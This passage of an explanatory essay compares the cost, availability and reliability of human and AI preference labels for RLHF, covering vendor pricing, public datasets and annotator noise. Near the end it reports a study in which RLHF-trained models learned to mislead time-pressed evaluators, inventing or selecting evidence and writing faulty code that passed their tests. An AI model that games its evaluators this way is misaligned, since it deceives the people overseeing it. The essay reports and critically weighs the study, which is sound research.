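Lambert describes a smaller contract, with six weekly deliveries, that costs about $500,000. The lab uses the early deliveries mostly for calibration and hopes to see gains by week four or five. Deliveries get larger towards the end, and the lab relies on the last ones for most of the improvement.

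This timetable is quite risky for the buyer. If the weekly deliveries were all the same size, each would cost about $83,000, and the lab would have spent between $333,000 and $417,000 by the time it hoped to see a clear improvement. Because the deliveries grow, the true figure is somewhat lower. Even so, a lab that discovers a serious problem in week five has only one more delivery to fix it.

$500,000 buys 100,000 labels at $5 each. If the lab discards a fifth of them, it keeps 80,000, at an effective price of $6.25 each. If it wants three labels for every pair, those 80,000 labels cover only about 26,700 pairs. The $5 price and the discarded fifth are illustrations, and Lambert gives no rejection rate.

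Published studies often spend far less. *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges* reported spending $720 on 2,000 human labels, or 36 cents each. Lambert's smaller contract costs nearly 700 times as much and, on the assumptions above, yields 40 times as many usable labels. The cheaper labels may have been good enough for that paper's purpose. But at an average AI trainer's wage, 36 cents pays for less than a minute of work, even with no vendor taking a cut, and that is too little time to read long answers carefully.

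Lambert says that vendors often discount the first batches to get training teams hooked, so a lab may pay more for its second contract and can't reliably estimate the cost of a long project from the price of a pilot.

### The same comparisons from an AI labeller

Lambert puts the price of an AI preference label at less than $0.01, using GPT-4o as his example. OpenAI released that model in 2024, so the figure is dated. He expects the price gap between human and AI labels to keep growing, because human labour costs stay roughly flat while models of a given ability get cheaper. A lab could spend some of the saving on a stronger model that takes longer over each comparison.

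Suppose a lab wants 1.4 million comparisons, about as many as Meta collected for Llama 2. At Lambert's prices, they would cost:

| Labeller | Price per label | Cost of 1.4 million labels |
|---|---|---|
| Human, low estimate | $1 | $1.4 million |
| Human, high estimate | $10 | $14 million |
| AI | Under $0.01 | Under $14,000 |

We can't work out Meta's actual bill from the prices, and this estimate leaves out fixed costs. A lab that switches to AI labels still has fixed costs, since someone has to write the labelling prompt and check the results. These may exceed the cost of the labels. One researcher on the $500,000 salary I made up for the earlier example would cost more than $14,000 in two weeks.

 

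The lower price of AI labels opened RLHF to many people who couldn't afford human ones, and Lambert says AI feedback eventually became the default. But he reports that frontier labs still treat human preference data as a substantial competitive advantage. A lab that pays a hundred or a thousand times more for a human label presumably thinks the label is worth more, though that's only weak evidence that it is. Lambert suggests that some of the advantage may come from the labs' collections of prompts, or from signals users give unintentionally.

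### Does human data cost more than computing power?

Two estimates differ widely, and neither measures the cost of preference labels, though people could easily assume they do.

Zhu and Kang estimated in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* that data labelling in 2024 cost about 3.1 times as much as the computing power for training leading models. They calculated the labelling cost by adding up estimated revenues of labelling companies, including Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor and Labelbox. The computing cost is the sum of publicly reported costs for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Mistral Large, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 2.

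The two totals cover different things. The vendors' revenue covers a year of work for all their customers, including labels for experiments and unreleased models. The computing total covers only the final training run of each of six models. It leaves out failed runs, earlier research, the cost of building data centres, and Google's models, although Google buys data from Surge AI. These differences inflate the cost of data relative to computing, but the vendors' revenue also leaves out any money labs spend on annotators they hire directly.

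Measured more broadly, labs' computing costs are far larger than any one data vendor's revenue. The Decoder's *OpenAI has reportedly misjudged its cash burn by $80 billion* says that OpenAI expected to spend over $9 billion on training in 2025. Scale AI expected sales of $2 billion that year from all its customers, according to a Bloomberg report that Zhu and Kang quote. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* put Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, though some of that money pays for serving customers rather than training.

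Zhu and Kang also report that labelling costs grew 88-fold between 2023 and 2024, while computing costs grew 1.3-fold. They attribute the first figure to Mercor's growth from a tiny base and don't expect such growth to continue. The 88-fold figure is hard to believe even for past growth. Scale AI earned about $870 million in 2024. If its revenue had grown 88-fold, it would have earned only about $10 million in 2023, which seems far too little for a company that was already labelling data for OpenAI in 2019. The figure may be an average of the companies' separate growth rates, in which case it is a poor measure of growth in total spending.

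In their two case studies, Zhu and Kang assume that each human-made training example would cost $100. MiniMax-M1, a Chinese reasoning model, used about $500,000 of computing power and 140,000 examples, so its data would cost $14 million, or 28 times as much as the computing. SkyRL-SQL, a model that writes database queries, used $360 of computing power and 600 examples, so its data would cost $60,000, about 167 times as much as the computing.

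They point out that the data would still cost more than the computing if their $100 price were ten times too high. That's a fair defence for difficult problems with worked answers, and $100 is plausible for a long task by an expert, but it's much too high for an ordinary preference label. At $5 each, 140,000 labels would cost $700,000, only 1.4 times MiniMax-M1's computing bill.

*The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (Kandpal and Raffel, 2025) estimates what it would have cost to pay people to write the training text for 64 language models from scratch. The models were released between 2016 and 2024. If a person writes 30 words a minute and earns $3.85 an hour, the text would have cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the models.

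A person who writes 30 words a minute produces 1,800 words an hour. If they are paid just under $4 an hour, each word costs about a fifth of a cent, and a hypothetical dataset of a trillion words would cost about $2.1 billion.

The estimate is conservative in two respects, because Kandpal and Raffel deliberately chose a low wage and a writing speed of 30 words a minute leaves little time for research or revision. But it assumes that a developer would have to commission every word. People had already written most of the text for other reasons, and a developer might license it for much less than the cost of writing it again. The result supports their moral argument that writers deserve payment, but it doesn't measure what labs spend, since labs seldom pay for this text. It also concerns the huge body of writing that models learn from before RLHF begins, whereas preference labels are a separate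 and tiny purchase.

### What the vendors' revenues include

Vendors' sales at least show how much labs are spending on human work. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*, published in July 2026, reports that Mercor had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025. About 91% of it, or roughly $559 million, came from companies that make foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. Mercor has told investors that its biggest customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

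Sales have grown since. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, said in November 2026 that the company had made $250 million in gross sales in its latest month, a rate of $3 billion a year (NDTV, *At 23, Two Indian-Origin Billionaires Double Wealth, Now Worth $4.2 Billion Each*). Inc. Russia reports that Handshake, another vendor, passed $1 billion in annualised gross revenue earlier that year. Both figures are gross, so they include contractors' pay, which probably makes up most of the total.

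Nobody outside the companies seems to know how much of the $559 million in revenue pays for preference labels, but it can't be anywhere near all of it. At $5 a label, that sum would buy about 112 million labels in six months, some 80 times as many as Meta collected for Llama 2. Dagens PS describes Mercor's experts writing clinical cases, legal questions and mathematical problems hard enough to make a model fail, then correcting its answers. *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) describes a business built on evaluations, training data and simulated workplaces where AI agents can practise. The revenue can therefore also cover rubrics, demonstrations (answers that people write for a model to imitate) and whole training environments.

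Environments alone can be very expensive. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, says a simulated website for training agents often costs about $20,000 and that OpenAI has bought hundreds of them. At that price, two hundred would cost $4 million. In a newsletter post, Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year.

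Chinese labs are buying similar data. 虎嗅网's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) reports that vendors quote 1,000 to 3,000 yuan, roughly $150 to $440, for one record of a user's behavior in an application. A record of a complete work process can cost about 10,000 yuan. Even the cheapest of these records costs many times more than a typical preference label.

Some of these purchases are also more reusable than preference labels. SemiAnalysis notes that a lab can buy a simulated website once and reuse it for later models. Vendors also benefit when they can sell the same data more than once. Inc. Russia reports that micro1 sells some ready-made datasets to several customers, with gross margins of 80% to 90%. On-policy preference labels are poorly suited to resale because they record judgments of one lab's model, and they lose value as that model changes. The lab therefore bears their whole cost and has to pay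 again for the next round.

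## Why can academic groups not reproduce it?

A university group with a $500,000 grant could afford a small contract with a data vendor, but it probably still couldn't reproduce what a frontier lab does with preference labels. The remaining obstacles have little to do with the price of a label.

"Reproduce" could mean collecting a similar dataset, following the same procedure, or ending up with an equally good model. Several good datasets are now public, although most came from companies. Following a frontier lab's procedure is harder, because the labs keep most of it secret. Matching the final model is harder still, because it also depends on pretraining, prompts and computing power, so a group with exactly the same labels could still end up with a worse model.

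### What money doesn't buy

A small customer first has to get the attention of vendors that favour big budgets and famous names. Lambert compares finding a vendor to getting Nvidia's best chips, and says both depend on who you know. A well-known university lab may do better than its budget suggests, because vendors like to have respected customers. Others may have to settle for a newer vendor. *Futures of the data foundry business model*, an article in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, suggests that new vendors can get started by serving the customers Scale AI turns away.

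For academics, the contract is probably a worse problem than the queue. According to Lambert, the default terms often forbid customers from releasing the data openly. That doesn't matter to a company that wants to keep its labels private, but it means that even if a university group publishes its results, nobody outside the group can check the labels or retrain the reward model.

Some customers get better terms. Nvidia bought labels through Scale AI and published them under a licence that allows commercial use. Hugging Face, which hosts open models and datasets, published No Robots, a set of human-written answers that Lambert's team there had commissioned.

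Publishing preference data also requires the right to publish the answers being compared. Several AI companies forbid customers from using their models' output to develop competing models. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) explains that Nvidia therefore took its answers from 17 models whose terms allowed commercial use, and signed an agreement with the French developer Mistral to release answers from two of them. The prompts came from publicly shared conversations, and Nvidia replaced ChatGPT's side with text from the permitted models. This keeps the dataset legally safe for companies, but it leaves out answers from the leading proprietary models.

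The instructions that annotators follow are even harder to get. Lambert says in *Lecture 8* of his RLHF course that labs normally don't release them. OpenAI published the full instructions for its 2022 project but later deleted them. Lambert recovered the document and now hosts a copy.

Without the instructions, an outside group doesn't know what the lab's labels were meant to reward. OpenAI gave its annotators different priorities for training and for evaluation, so an outsider could easily guess wrong. Outsiders also can't check whether a finished model behaves as the annotators were told it should. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave, but Lambert points out that the link between the labels and the models' behaviour remains largely unaudited.

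Different vendors can produce different labels even when their instructions are similar. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Nvidia used Scale AI for general, scientific and programming questions, and a company called Translated for other languages. Scale AI's annotators tended to call one answer clearly better, while the averaged judgments from Translated's annotators clustered around no preference. Nvidia suspects that Scale AI may have trained its annotators to give stronger judgments, though the multilingual prompts may also have been easier, which would make the answers closer in quality.

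Academic projects are also slow, and labels lose value as the model being trained changes. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Nvidia chose models that were popular in August 2024. It released the dataset in March 2025, which is quick by university standards, but some of the models were already dated. Even a faster release wouldn't make a public dataset on-policy for most people who download it, because they are training different models from the ones that wrote the responses.

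### Hugging Face's first attempt

Lambert worked at Hugging Face when it first bought preference labels for models it was training. The team signed a six-week contract and hoped to see its model improve within that time.

In Interconnects, Lambert writes that the team wasn't well enough prepared for RLHF to get meaningful gains on its evaluations. The data deliveries kept coming, so the team spent the last weeks collecting labels on answers from models it wasn't confident in.

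An academic group's labels may be good even if its model doesn't improve. The group can't easily tell, because it judges labels largely by whether they improve a model, and that requires a training pipeline it already trusts. If the pipeline is new, the fault could be in the labels, the reward model, the reinforcement learning or the evaluations. A frontier lab can rule out most of these because it trained an earlier model the same way a few months before.

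This is one person's recollection of one contract, so it doesn't show how often newcomers fail. But a university group would probably do no better, since Hugging Face had engineers and computing power and was well known in the field. A newcomer could catch the bugs by practising on public labels before signing a contract, but that wouldn't test the weekly cycle of collecting labels on its own model and retraining it.

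Lambert reports that newcomers often use AI labels or somebody else's reward model instead of collecting their own human preference data, and that academics study AI labellers so heavily partly because they can't afford human ones.

### The advantage of having users

Frontier labs also have millions of users, some of whom compare answers without pay. ChatGPT, for example, has sometimes shown people two answers and asked which they prefer. Lambert says a company may train on these choices or only use them to evaluate its models, depending on the product. Either way, the company learns what people are currently asking.

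The closest thing outsiders have to the labs' preference data is Chatbot Arena, a public website that started with academic sponsorship in 2023. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. Arena publishes a ranking based on the votes, and developers can learn from the prompts and votes their own models receive.

Some developers get much more of this data than others. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, combined records of about 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models. They estimated each developer's share of the data from its share of the contests:

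| Who received the data | Estimated share |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 20.4% |
| Google | 19.2% |
| 83 open-weight models together | 29.7% |
| 41 fully open-source models together | 8.9% |

Anyone can download an open-weight model, and fully open-source models have less restrictive terms. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic together received 62.8%, which was 68 times the combined share of the leading academic and non-profit developers. So the Allen Institute for AI, Stanford, Princeton and Berkeley together received just under 1%.

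Arena's own choices account for part of the gap. It showed some models far more often than others. The highest daily rate for models from OpenAI or Google was 34%, about ten times the highest rate for the Allen Institute. Arena also retired open models more often than proprietary ones. Some companies gained further exposure by testing unreleased versions. Singh and colleagues counted 27 such versions from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4.

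A developer that hosts its own model for Arena sees every prompt sent to that model. If someone else hosts it, the developer often has to rely on public data or ask Arena for the model's contests, and Arena shares only 20% of them, though it includes the votes. This puts university groups at a disadvantage, because they are less likely to be able to host a large model for public use.

To measure the effect of Arena data, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on three different training mixtures. They compared each version's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, on 500 prompts from Arena. The version trained without Arena data won 23.5% of the comparisons, the one with 30% Arena data won 42.7%, and the one with 70% won 49.9%. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, they scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%, in the same order, so the Arena data didn't improve the model on every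 measure.

Part of the gain may come from repeated prompts. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of Arena's prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025, so having one month's prompts helps a lab prepare for the next month's ranking.

LMArena disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It objected that the experiment used a fixed set of 500 prompts and an LLM judge, with no human votes, and so couldn't establish a gain on Arena itself. That criticism is fair, and the experiment is also weak evidence about preference labels in particular, because the model learned by imitating text, without a reward model. The experiment does suggest that having real prompts and answers helps a developer do well on similar prompts.

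LMArena also said that open models accounted for 40.9% of the contests, while the paper had implied less than 9%. Most of this disagreement is about which models count as open. Singh and colleagues give 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for open-weight ones, a total of 38.6%, which is close to LMArena's figure. Both sides have an interest in the dispute, since several of the paper's researchers work at Cohere, which enters models in Arena's rankings, and LMArena was defending its own product.

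Singh and colleagues asked Arena to retire open and proprietary models at equal rates, and to return to a sampling method its organisers had proposed, which favours pairs of models whose order is still uncertain. LMArena promised to mark retired models clearly, state its testing rules more explicitly and label some new scores as provisional, but it defended showing the best models more often because visitors prefer good answers. This is reasonable for a website that wants visitors, but it gives the most data to developers whose models already lead.

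None of the promised changes would give small developers a larger share. Arena now also sells model comparisons to companies. In his lecture, Lambert reports that its annualised revenue reached about $100 million in 2026, some eight months after it began selling them.

### What open projects have managed

*OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes OpenAssistant, the boldest attempt to do without vendors. More than 13,500 volunteers wrote prompts, wrote replies as the assistant, rated messages and ranked competing replies. The project used points and leaderboards to keep them interested, and gave moderators a "Trollboard" of the users who drew the most complaints. It collected 161,443 messages in 35 languages without paying the volunteers, though companies donated the computing power.

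Volunteers aren't representative of the public. Of 270 volunteers surveyed, 89% were men, and the median age was 26. A few enthusiasts also did a large share of the work, so their tastes count for more in the data.

OpenAssistant then followed the procedure OpenAI had published in 2022, with disappointing results. RLHF raised a 30-billion-parameter model's score in a chatbot ranking from 979 to 1,068, but lowered its programming score from 0.20 to 0.15 and left its results on two broader tests almost unchanged. Kilcher and colleagues suspect that part of the problem was that OpenAssistant's volunteers had ranked replies written by people, while OpenAI's annotators had compared answers from OpenAI's own model. OpenAssistant already had its volunteers' rankings because it used them for quality control. The explanation is plausible and fits the other evidence for on-policy data, but the two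 projects also differed in their models, annotators and tests.

Other researchers have collected the kind of data that labs hadn't made public. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) examines how preferences differ between people. The usual datasets hide these differences by leaving out who gave each label. An Oxford-led team recruited 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, through the research platform Prolific. Each person filled in a survey about their background and values, then talked to AI models about neutral, personal and controversial subjects. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a sliding scale. The best-rated model then continued the conversation.

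PRISM deliberately gave participants no instructions on what makes an answer good. They largely agreed that factual accuracy and fluency matter, but they were split on whether an AI model should reflect their own values. Ratings on that question averaged 54 out of 100 and varied widely.

The PRISM project was cheap. Participants earned £9 an hour and took 70 minutes on average, so the total pay was about £15,750 before the platform's fees. But the dataset has limits as training material. Everyone used English, and there is little evidence about long answers because the researchers told the models to use 50 words or fewer. Researchers still use the dataset because they have few alternatives. *PRISM-X* (2026), a study of how to tailor models to individual users, used PRISM because few datasets record what such work needs.

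Meta found another weakness in PRISM. People can only express a preference if the answers differ in the way they care about. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would like an answer that draws on their faith and others a secular one, but their choices won't show this difference if every answer is secular.

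The 21 models that Zhang and colleagues tested leaned heavily towards secular answers and answers that stress self-expression. When the researchers drew four answers from one model in the usual way, at least one was traditional only 15% of the time on average. Asking the model for four answers at once and telling it to represent diverse values raised the figure to 60%.

They then rebuilt PRISM's comparisons with the more varied answers and tried to train models towards particular values. Models fine-tuned on the usual kinds of answers beat the originals about half the time. Those trained on the varied answers won around 70% to 90% of the time. The same AI model chose the preferred answers and judged the results, so the win rates are probably too high. The difference between the versions of the data is more trustworthy, because that model did both jobs for every version.

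Meta used this method to build Community Alignment, for which 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India made 233,319 choices. About two-thirds of those choices are in languages other than English. At least ten people answered each of 2,582 shared prompts, so researchers can see how opinion divides on a single question. Any university could copy the method for varying the answers, since it takes only a sentence or two of instructions, but the labels are expensive. Meta's annotators earned $28 to $90 an hour. If each choice took three minutes, which is only an assumption, their pay came to between $330,000 and $1.05 million.

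Nvidia has been the steadiest publisher of human preference data for general training. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong et al., 2024) provided ratings of about 10,000 pairs of answers, and Nvidia later released *HelpSteer2-Preference* and then *HelpSteer3-Preference*. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Nvidia required annotators of scientific questions to have a relevant degree and annotators of code to have worked as software engineers. Reward models trained on this data scored 82.4% on RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model picks the better answer. The previous best score was about ten points lower.

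| Dataset | Who ran it | Annotators | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | Open-source volunteers | More than 13,500 volunteers | 161,443 messages, with ranked replies |
| PRISM | Oxford-led team | 1,500 people from Prolific | 27,172 exchanges with rated answers |
| HelpSteer2 | Nvidia | About 1,000, through Scale AI | 10,681 rated pairs |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | Nvidia | Three to five per pair, through Scale AI | 7,118 pairs |
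| HelpSteer3-Preference | Nvidia | More than 6,400, through Scale AI and Translated | 40,476 pairs |
| Community Alignment | Meta | 3,603, through a labelling platform | 233,319 choices among four answers |

Anyone can download the four datasets from companies, but an academic group could not necessarily have made them, and they don't show how frontier labs work. Lambert writes in his textbook that, as of 2026, no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. In his lecture, he makes the slightly weaker claim that very few do, and gives the HelpSteer series as the best example.

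### Does it take a million labels?

HelpSteer2 is the best public evidence that a smaller group can train a good reward model without data on the scale of Llama 2, for which Meta bought more than a million comparisons. In June 2024, a reward model trained on HelpSteer2's 10,681 pairs scored 92.0% on RewardBench and took first place, ahead of models from Google, OpenAI and Cohere.

The winning reward model was built on an in-house Nvidia model with 340 billion parameters, which surely helped. But Nvidia also trained Llama 3 70B, which anyone could download, on several public datasets separately. It scored 88.8% with HelpSteer2, 79.1% with OpenAssistant, and 73.9% with Anthropic's public labels, which are more than ten times as numerous as HelpSteer2's. On this test, a small, careful dataset beat much larger ones.

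The count of ten thousand pairs understates the work. At least three annotators rated each answer on five qualities, including correctness and verbosity, and each set of ratings went through at least two human reviews. Nvidia and Scale AI discarded about half of the data they collected. If Nvidia kept about three people's ratings for each pair, it must have paid annotators to read a pair about 64,000 times. At an illustrative $5 per reading, that would cost about $320,000.

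Nvidia was just as strict with direct preferences. It scored each annotator's preference from −3 to 3 and kept the three scores closest to each other. If four people gave −3, −1, 2 and 3, the closest three were −1, 2 and 3, which still disagreed too much, so Nvidia dropped the pair. It also dropped every pair whose average rounded to zero. OpenAI, by contrast, had found in 2020 that even doubtful labels were worth keeping. The two results may be compatible, since OpenAI usually bought one label per pair and Nvidia bought several, but nobody appears to have tested both policies on the same data.

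There are also reasons to discount the benchmark. Wang and colleagues themselves say in the HelpSteer3-Preference paper that RewardBench is no longer useful for comparing the best reward models. In its mathematics questions, for instance, the right answers are formatted differently from the wrong ones, so a reward model can score well by recognising the format. HelpSteer2 also did worse on an optional part of RewardBench drawn from older preference datasets, where Llama 3 70B scored 66.5% with it and 68.8% with Anthropic's labels. Nvidia reported this part separately and left it out of the headline score.

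So a good reward model doesn't require a million labels, but a good chat model may. In October 2024, Nvidia trained a chat model on its preference data, only 6,766 pairs, and the model ranked first on Arena Hard, a benchmark with an LLM judge. But Nvidia started from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, which Meta had already trained to be a helpful assistant. Meta had reported using 10 million examples for that kind of training on the previous version, Llama 3. Nvidia's pairs therefore improved a model that had probably already learned from a huge amount of private data. A university group that starts from the same model gets the same benefit without reproducing Meta's work, and that may be enough for many research questions.

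An academic group that collected its own preference labels would still need enough computing power to find out whether they were any good. Nvidia collected preference labels alongside the HelpSteer2 ratings but released them later. The *HelpSteer2-Preference* paper explains that the team had lacked the resources to run the experiments that would show the labels' value. If a team at Nvidia can run short of computing power or staff for this, a university group very likely will too.

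## How reliable are human labels and AI labels?

Lambert recalls a rule of thumb from early debates about RLAIF that human labels have high noise and low bias, while AI labels have the opposite. The claim about noise mostly holds up. AI labellers do have biases, but so do people, who tend to trust confident answers and miss errors when they're short of time.

On ordinary chat, AI labels agree with people about as often as people agree with each other. On expert work, they usually do somewhat worse.

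### What an agreement rate implies

An agreement rate allows a rough estimate of accuracy. Suppose each annotator is right with probability p, where "right" means choosing the answer that careful people would settle on if they had time to discuss the pair. Suppose too that one annotator's mistakes are independent of another's. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is:

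a = p² + (1 − p)²

Solving for p gives:

p = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

If a is 63%, p is about 76%, so annotators whose agreement is only 13 points above chance would each be right about three times out of four. A majority vote of five of them would be right about 90% of the time, and a vote of eleven about 97%.

The 63% is the rate at which Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers agreed in 2022, and the formula treats both groups as equally accurate. If the researchers were right 90% of the time, the crowdworkers were right about 66% of the time, and a majority vote of five crowdworkers would be right about 78% of the time.

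Now suppose an AI labeller is wrong on a fixed 15% of pairs. It's more accurate than a single annotator. But if a lab asks it about the same pair five times, it makes the same mistake five times, so 15% of the results are still wrong. Here is what $10,000 would buy at $5 per human label (an illustration) and one cent per AI label (Lambert's upper estimate):

| What the lab buys | Pairs covered | Share of pairs labelled correctly |
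|---|---|---|
| One human label per pair | 2,000 | 76% |
| Five human labels per pair, with a majority vote | 400 | 90% |
| One AI label per pair | 1,000,000 | 85% |
| Five AI labels per pair, with a majority vote | 200,000 | 85% |

Five annotators give the most accurate labels, but they cover only 400 pairs, while the AI labeller covers a million. Most labs would presumably choose the million, which would be right if the AI labeller's mistakes were scattered at random across the pairs. The reward model averages over scattered mistakes much as it does over human noise, even though the labeller would repeat each mistake if asked again. Systematic mistakes are more dangerous. If the 15% of pairs the labeller gets wrong are mostly ones in which the worse answer was longer, the reward model learns to favour long answers.

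The 90% figure for five annotators also assumes that they make mistakes independently. Suppose 26% of pairs have an obvious winner and the other 74% are toss-ups, which annotators answer at random. Two annotators would still agree 63% of the time, but a vote of five would be no more accurate than one person's label.

Most of the disagreement between annotators and researchers in OpenAI's 2020 summarisation project seems to have come from random mistakes. Replacing one annotator with a majority vote of three raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. By a rough calculation, it should have risen to about 78% if mistakes were independent and the researchers were no more accurate than the annotators. Voting wouldn't have helped at all if every disagreement had been over two summaries that were about equally good.

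Shared mistakes are harder to detect because they increase agreement. If every annotator makes the same mistake on 10% of pairs and is right 76% of the time on the rest, their agreement rate rises from 63% to 67%, while each person's accuracy falls from 76% to 68%. In the extreme case, annotators who are right only 24% of the time also agree 63% of the time, which is the formula's second solution.

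*AltRA-Test* (2026) proposes a statistical test of whether an AI judge can replace a human annotator. It includes simulations in which annotators who make mistakes tend to choose similar labels. Real annotators have several biases of this kind.

### Confident answers and missed errors

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested whether an answer's tone affects how many mistakes people find in it. The researchers gave language models hidden instructions to answer either cautiously or authoritatively. Crowdworkers then marked the errors in each answer, and the researchers carefully checked 300 examples for each type of error.

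The crowdworkers missed many factual errors, and they missed more when the answer was assertive. They reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer. The cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong.

Hosking and colleagues also had other annotators rate answers from 1 to 5 by whatever standards they liked, and worked out how much each type of error lowered the rating. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it the most, while factual errors and misstatements of the user's request lowered it much less. A single overall judgment can therefore fail to reflect quite serious mistakes.

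The ratings also rose with assertiveness (correlation 0.68). This doesn't show that confidence alone earned the higher ratings, since better answers may also sound more confident. The error-marking experiment is stronger evidence because the researchers changed the tone deliberately and checked the facts separately. They were checking their own hypothesis, though, and the models date from 2023. But the finding is about readers, and there's no obvious reason people would trust a confident tone less now.

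Time pressure adds to the problem. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used questions with known answers. In one task, a model read a story, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators from Upwork had three minutes each to decide which answer was correct, and they could consult the story. They earned $3 for a correct decision and $1.50 for a wrong one, so they had an incentive to be accurate.

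| Task | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, reward model trained for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models barely became more accurate. On the story questions, they learned to invent or select supporting evidence and to argue more consistently for the wrong answer. On the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to check each program and could run their own tests. The trained model's faulty programs often passed those tests, and their tangled code was harder to read.

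With the first of those reward models, the evaluators' overall error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than guessing. If their mistakes were independent, a majority vote of five evaluators would then be right only about 34% of the time, compared with 41.5% for a single evaluator.

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, raises serious doubts about how the models became so misleading. It examined the code and found that training cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model didn't see the story at all. This training could hardly teach a model to answer correctly, though it could still teach it to sound convincing.

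Chandna and colleagues re-ran one of the two story experiments with the full text, a newer model and some other changes. This time RLHF raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They didn't repeat the study with human evaluators, and they accept that training on human approval can create an incentive to mislead. But their result makes the original paper poor evidence that an ordinary RLHF pipeline leads models to mislead people.

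The bugs matter less when judging how reliable people are. Whatever produced the misleading answers, evaluators who were trying to judge them correctly accepted about two-thirds of the wrong ones. Labs often ask annotators to judge long answers quickly, and those annotators usually don't know which answers are wrong either.

### When inconsistency leans one way

Noise is harmless only if it's equally likely to push a label in either direction. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found cases where it wasn't. They looked for people who had rated the same or very similar material more than once in two public datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms. In PluriHarms, 100 annotators scored how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100.

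The same person sometimes gives very different scores to identical or similar text. A PRISM participant saw an AI model respond to "Hello" with a greeting and an offer of help, and rated the exchange 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. A PluriHarms annotator gave a harm score of 100 to one request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and a score of 0 to a similar request in different words.

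Ghafouri and colleagues split the PluriHarms annotators at the median level of inconsistency and found that the less consistent half also gave lower harm scores, by about 13 points on average. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. A lab that hired more annotators of the same kind would get a more precise average, but that average would still be too permissive if the consistent annotators are right.

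Consistency may not show that an annotator is reliable. Somebody who gives nearly every prompt a score of 95 will look consistent, because the scale leaves no room for large differences, and will also have a high average. Part of the 13-point gap could come from this. The software that matched prompts required only moderate similarity, so some annotators who scored matched prompts differently may have noticed real differences. These were also ratings of single items, whereas labs usually collect comparisons. Ghafouri and colleagues say it's an open question whether filtering would produce better reward models.

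Their result is still evidence against the idea that human inconsistency averages out. It also complicates OpenAI's finding, based on judgments of summaries, that removing the least reliable annotators didn't help. Standards for judging harm are less settled than standards for judging summaries. In PluriHarms, demographic and psychological traits did little to predict who would be inconsistent, so a lab couldn't easily screen out inconsistent annotators in advance.

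People's preferences can also depend on what they think the system is capable of. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. An annotator who believes the car drives perfectly will prefer the cliff road. If training then produces a car that drives slightly less than perfectly, it could follow that preference and drive off the cliff. In the paper's human study, changing people's beliefs about the agent changed their preferences. The experiment didn't involve chat answers, but it suggests that labs should tell annotators what the model can do.

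### Annotators who ask a chatbot

An annotator can paste both answers into a chatbot and copy its choice, in which case the lab pays for a human label but gets an AI one. It is unclear how often this happens on preference projects, partly because annotators record their preference with a click, which leaves no text to inspect.

When annotators use the same chatbot, their agreement rate can become a misleading quality check. Suppose 40% of annotators use a chatbot that is wrong on a fixed 15% of pairs, while the others judge independently and are right 76% of the time. The overall agreement rate rises from 63% to about 71%. But on the pairs that the chatbot gets wrong, a majority vote of five annotators is right only about 41% of the time, down from 90%, because the chatbot users repeat its mistake instead of giving the independent judgment that the lab paid for.

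An AI's verdict can influence annotators even when they don't copy it. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), researchers showed people GPT-4's judgment whenever it differed from their own. People considered the judgment reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their choice in 34%. Some had presumably noticed a real mistake, while others may have deferred to a fluent explanation, as Hosking's crowdworkers did to an assertive answer. The figures don't separate the two.

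### How consistent is an AI labeller?

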